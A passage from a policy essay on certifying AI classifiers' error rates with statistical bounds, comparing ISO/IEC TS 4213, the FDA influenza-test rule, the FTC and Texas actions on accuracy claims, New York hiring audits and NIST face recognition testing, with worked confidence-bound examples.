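The international specification *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) already contains several rules that a certificate also needs. Test data must not overlap with training data, and developers must not use information from the test set to adjust the model. The test data should represent the intended use. The specification also warns against reporting a cross-validation result as the performance of the final model. Cross-validation trains and tests a series of models on different parts of one dataset, and none of them is the model that goes into use.

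TS 4213 deals with chance mainly through significance tests. It lists eight statistical methods, including Fisher's exact test and the McNemar test, and two corrections for multiple comparisons, one of them Bonferroni's. Their stated purpose is to establish when performance "differs meaningfully". A buyer can use them to judge which of two products is better, but they don't measure how often either one errs, which an authority would want to know. No heading in the specification concerns an upper bound on the error rate. The closest is the central limit theorem, which underlies the ordinary error bars that fail for very accurate classifiers.

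In one of its own examples, a new model reaches 97.8% accuracy on a dataset where the best earlier model reached 96.2%. If each had classified a separate random sample of 1,000 cases, they would have made 22 and 38 errors. A gap that large would arise between equally good models only about 4% of the time, so the new model's advantage would be statistically significant. But the significance test would not give an upper bound on the new model's error rate. The exact bound for 22 errors is 3.1%.

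ISO/IEC says that its *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), which reached the draft stage on 29 May 2026, will replace TS 4213. National standards bodies can still propose a section on bounds while the draft is in its enquiry phase. Two other projects mentioned in ETUC's newsletter could also affect certificates: ISO/IEC 24029-3, a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 26582, a proposed standard for assessing whether an AI system works correctly. Members were voting on both until late April 2026.

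### A legal limit that already uses a bound

Since 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required rapid influenza tests to meet a statistical bound on accuracy, under section 866.3328 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. If the manufacturer compares its test with an accepted molecular method, the two must agree on at least 80% of infected patients, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 70%. For uninfected patients, the figures are 95% and 90%. Other figures apply to comparisons with viral culture.

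Suppose a test detects 20 of 25 infections. The measured 80% meets the first condition, but the exact interval starts at 59%, so the test fails. With 72 of 90 infections detected, also 80%, the lower end rises to just over 70% and the test passes. The manufacturer can then certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the test misses at most 30% of infections. The confidence level is 97.5% because this one-sided statement uses only the lower end of the 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end.

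The manufacturer runs the study and calculates the figures, and the FDA reviews them. To account for distribution shift, manufacturers must also check every year that their tests still react to current strains of the virus. This laboratory check doesn't produce a new estimate of the error rate in patients, but it is more than most proposals for AI require.

An influenza test is easier to regulate than a fraud classifier because laboratories agree on what an infection is and all influenza tests do the same job, so the same limits suit every product. The rule shows that a regulator can write a bound into law and enforce it, but only for a narrow task with a reliable reference method.

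The FDA tends to consider performance goals for AI devices case by case. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for a complication of diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the system detected 87.2% of cases, against a goal of 85% set before the trial. The 95% confidence interval, from 81.8% to 91.2%, included the goal. The system also cleared 90.7% of patients without the condition, against a goal of 82.5%, and the whole confidence interval for this figure was above the goal.

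IDx-DR would have failed a rule that required the lower end of the interval to reach 85%. Its trial included about 200 patients with the condition, but a system that truly detects 87.2% of cases would need about 2,000 to have an 80% chance of passing. An authority that wants a bound therefore has to account for the size of a feasible trial when it sets the limit. The influenza rule does this by setting the lower limit ten points below the required detection rate.

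### Policing accuracy claims in advertising

Consumer protection law can punish a company for claiming more accuracy than it can show, though it sets no minimum accuracy. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action against Workado, which advertised 98% accuracy for its tool for recognising AI-written text. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general content, little better than a coin toss. The complaint says the developers had trained the model to work only on academic writing.

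The 98% claim failed because of the population, not sampling error. A careful certificate would have named academic texts as the application domain, so a customer who wanted to check blog posts could have seen that the certificate did not apply. The FTC's final order of August 2025 forbids Workado from making claims about the effectiveness of such products without competent and reliable evidence, but it sets no sample size or confidence level.

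A company could use a certificate as evidence for an accuracy claim. To support "at least 98% accurate" with 95% confidence, it would need to test the system on 149 randomly chosen texts and find no errors. If it tested 1,000 texts and got 20 wrong, the measured accuracy would be 98%, but the bound would support a claim of only about 97%.

The attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, in September 2024. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never invented something dangerous. The attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Under the settlement, if Pieces uses such a figure in its marketing, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor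 substantiate it.

A simple calculation would have raised doubts about the claim. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take 25,000 hours. The settlement requires the company to disclose its definition and method, which would let readers make this kind of calculation, but it doesn't require a bound.

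### Hiring audits and face recognition tests

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools at most a year before an employer uses them. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group and for their combinations:

impact ratio = (selection rate of the group) / (selection rate of the most selected group)

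The employer has to publish the ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a margin for chance, although the auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 400 applicants from one group and 4 of 20 from another. The ratio is 20% / 25%, or 0.8. One more selection in the smaller group would raise it to 1.0, and one fewer would lower it to 0.6. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell that it is based on so little data.

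The ratio doesn't measure error. A tool that picks applicants at random would score close to 1.0, so an employer could pass this audit with a useless tool. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports for only 18. They explain that employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. A rule requiring certificates would need to avoid this weakness, for example by having the authority decide which systems need one.

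The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers the best model of an independent test. Developers send NIST their face recognition software, and it runs the software on images they have never seen. NIST limits how often a developer may submit a new program, which makes it harder to learn about the hidden images by trial and error. It then publishes how often each program fails to match two pictures of the same person at a fixed, low rate of false matches, such as one in a million. NIST sets no pass mark, and its rankings show single rates instead of bounds.

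Sampling error can matter even when a test makes millions of comparisons, because the comparisons are not independent. Pictures of 3,000 people form about 4.5 million pairs of different people. If the comparisons were independent, 3 million without an error would be enough to support a false match rate of one in a million. But each face appears in 2,999 pairs, so one unusual face could cause many of the false matches. The effective sample size is closer to the number of people than to the number of pairs.

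NIST's results also show why an authority needs separate figures for each demographic group. In a 2019 report, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 programs and found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100.

The table compares these rules with the AI Act.

| Rule or test | Number required | Who calculates it | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None | Usually the provider | Not mentioned in the accuracy duty |
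| US influenza tests | 80% and 95% agreement, with lower limits of 70% and 90% | The manufacturer, with FDA review | Counts |
| FTC order on Workado | None, but claims need evidence | The company | No fixed rule |
| Texas settlement with Pieces | None, but the company must explain its figures | The company or an auditor | Not mentioned |
| New York hiring audits | None, but the employer must publish the ratios | An independent auditor | Ignored, except that small groups may be left out |
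| NIST face recognition tests | None | NIST | Not shown in the rankings |

The FDA's rule treats chance most strictly, but it relies on the manufacturer's own study, while NIST runs independent tests with no limit to enforce. An authority that wanted independent testing and an enforceable limit could have a public body draw and label the cases, as NIST does, and compare the bound with a limit written into the rules, as the FDA does.

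### Which uses are in force

Authorities, buyers and courts could use certificates in at least five ways. The table separates what already happens from what is still a proposal.

| Use | In force | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Market approval | A bound for US influenza tests | A public limit and a bound for AI systems, as Levy and Perl suggest |
| Procurement | Buyers may demand a bound by contract | A general duty to do so |
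| Audit reports | Voluntary inspections, some with exact tests, and New York's ratios without bounds | Mandatory bounds in audits of AI systems |
| Advertising claims | Companies need evidence for their figures | A bound as the standard form of that evidence |
| Evidence in court | US judges may consider a method's error rate | A certified failure rate as a legal benchmark |

Governments could require certificates in procurement without a new law. The agency could write a re-test on 1,000 decided claims into its contract. It would pay in full if the system passed and could cancel if the system clearly failed. If the result fell in between, the company would pay for a larger test. Governments could make such terms routine. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, but it sets no limit on errors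 and doesn't require a bound.

Of these uses, voluntary audits have been tried most in practice. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors already apply the exact binomial test. Trials of broader catalogues have been less encouraging. When Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald tried the Fraunhofer catalogue on an emotion recognition program, the process was slow, the program no longer had an active development team, and the assessment depended on complete documentation. A test on random cases would still have been possible, because it requires only the program's answers and the correct labels, but it would not have covered other matters in the catalogue, such as transparency and data protection.

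In court, a certificate can help show whether a method is reliable, but not whether it was right about one person. Under the US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges should consider the "known or potential rate of error" of a scientific technique before they admit expert evidence based on it. A bound on error for a stated population is better evidence of that rate than a score is. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016), it required a written warning that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. A certificate offered as evidence would need a similar warning.

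Claimants who contest a fraud investigation and the investigators who handle it learn more from the share of flags that were wrong than from the 4.1% bound. A rule on certificates should therefore give claimants access to the full counts as well as the bound.
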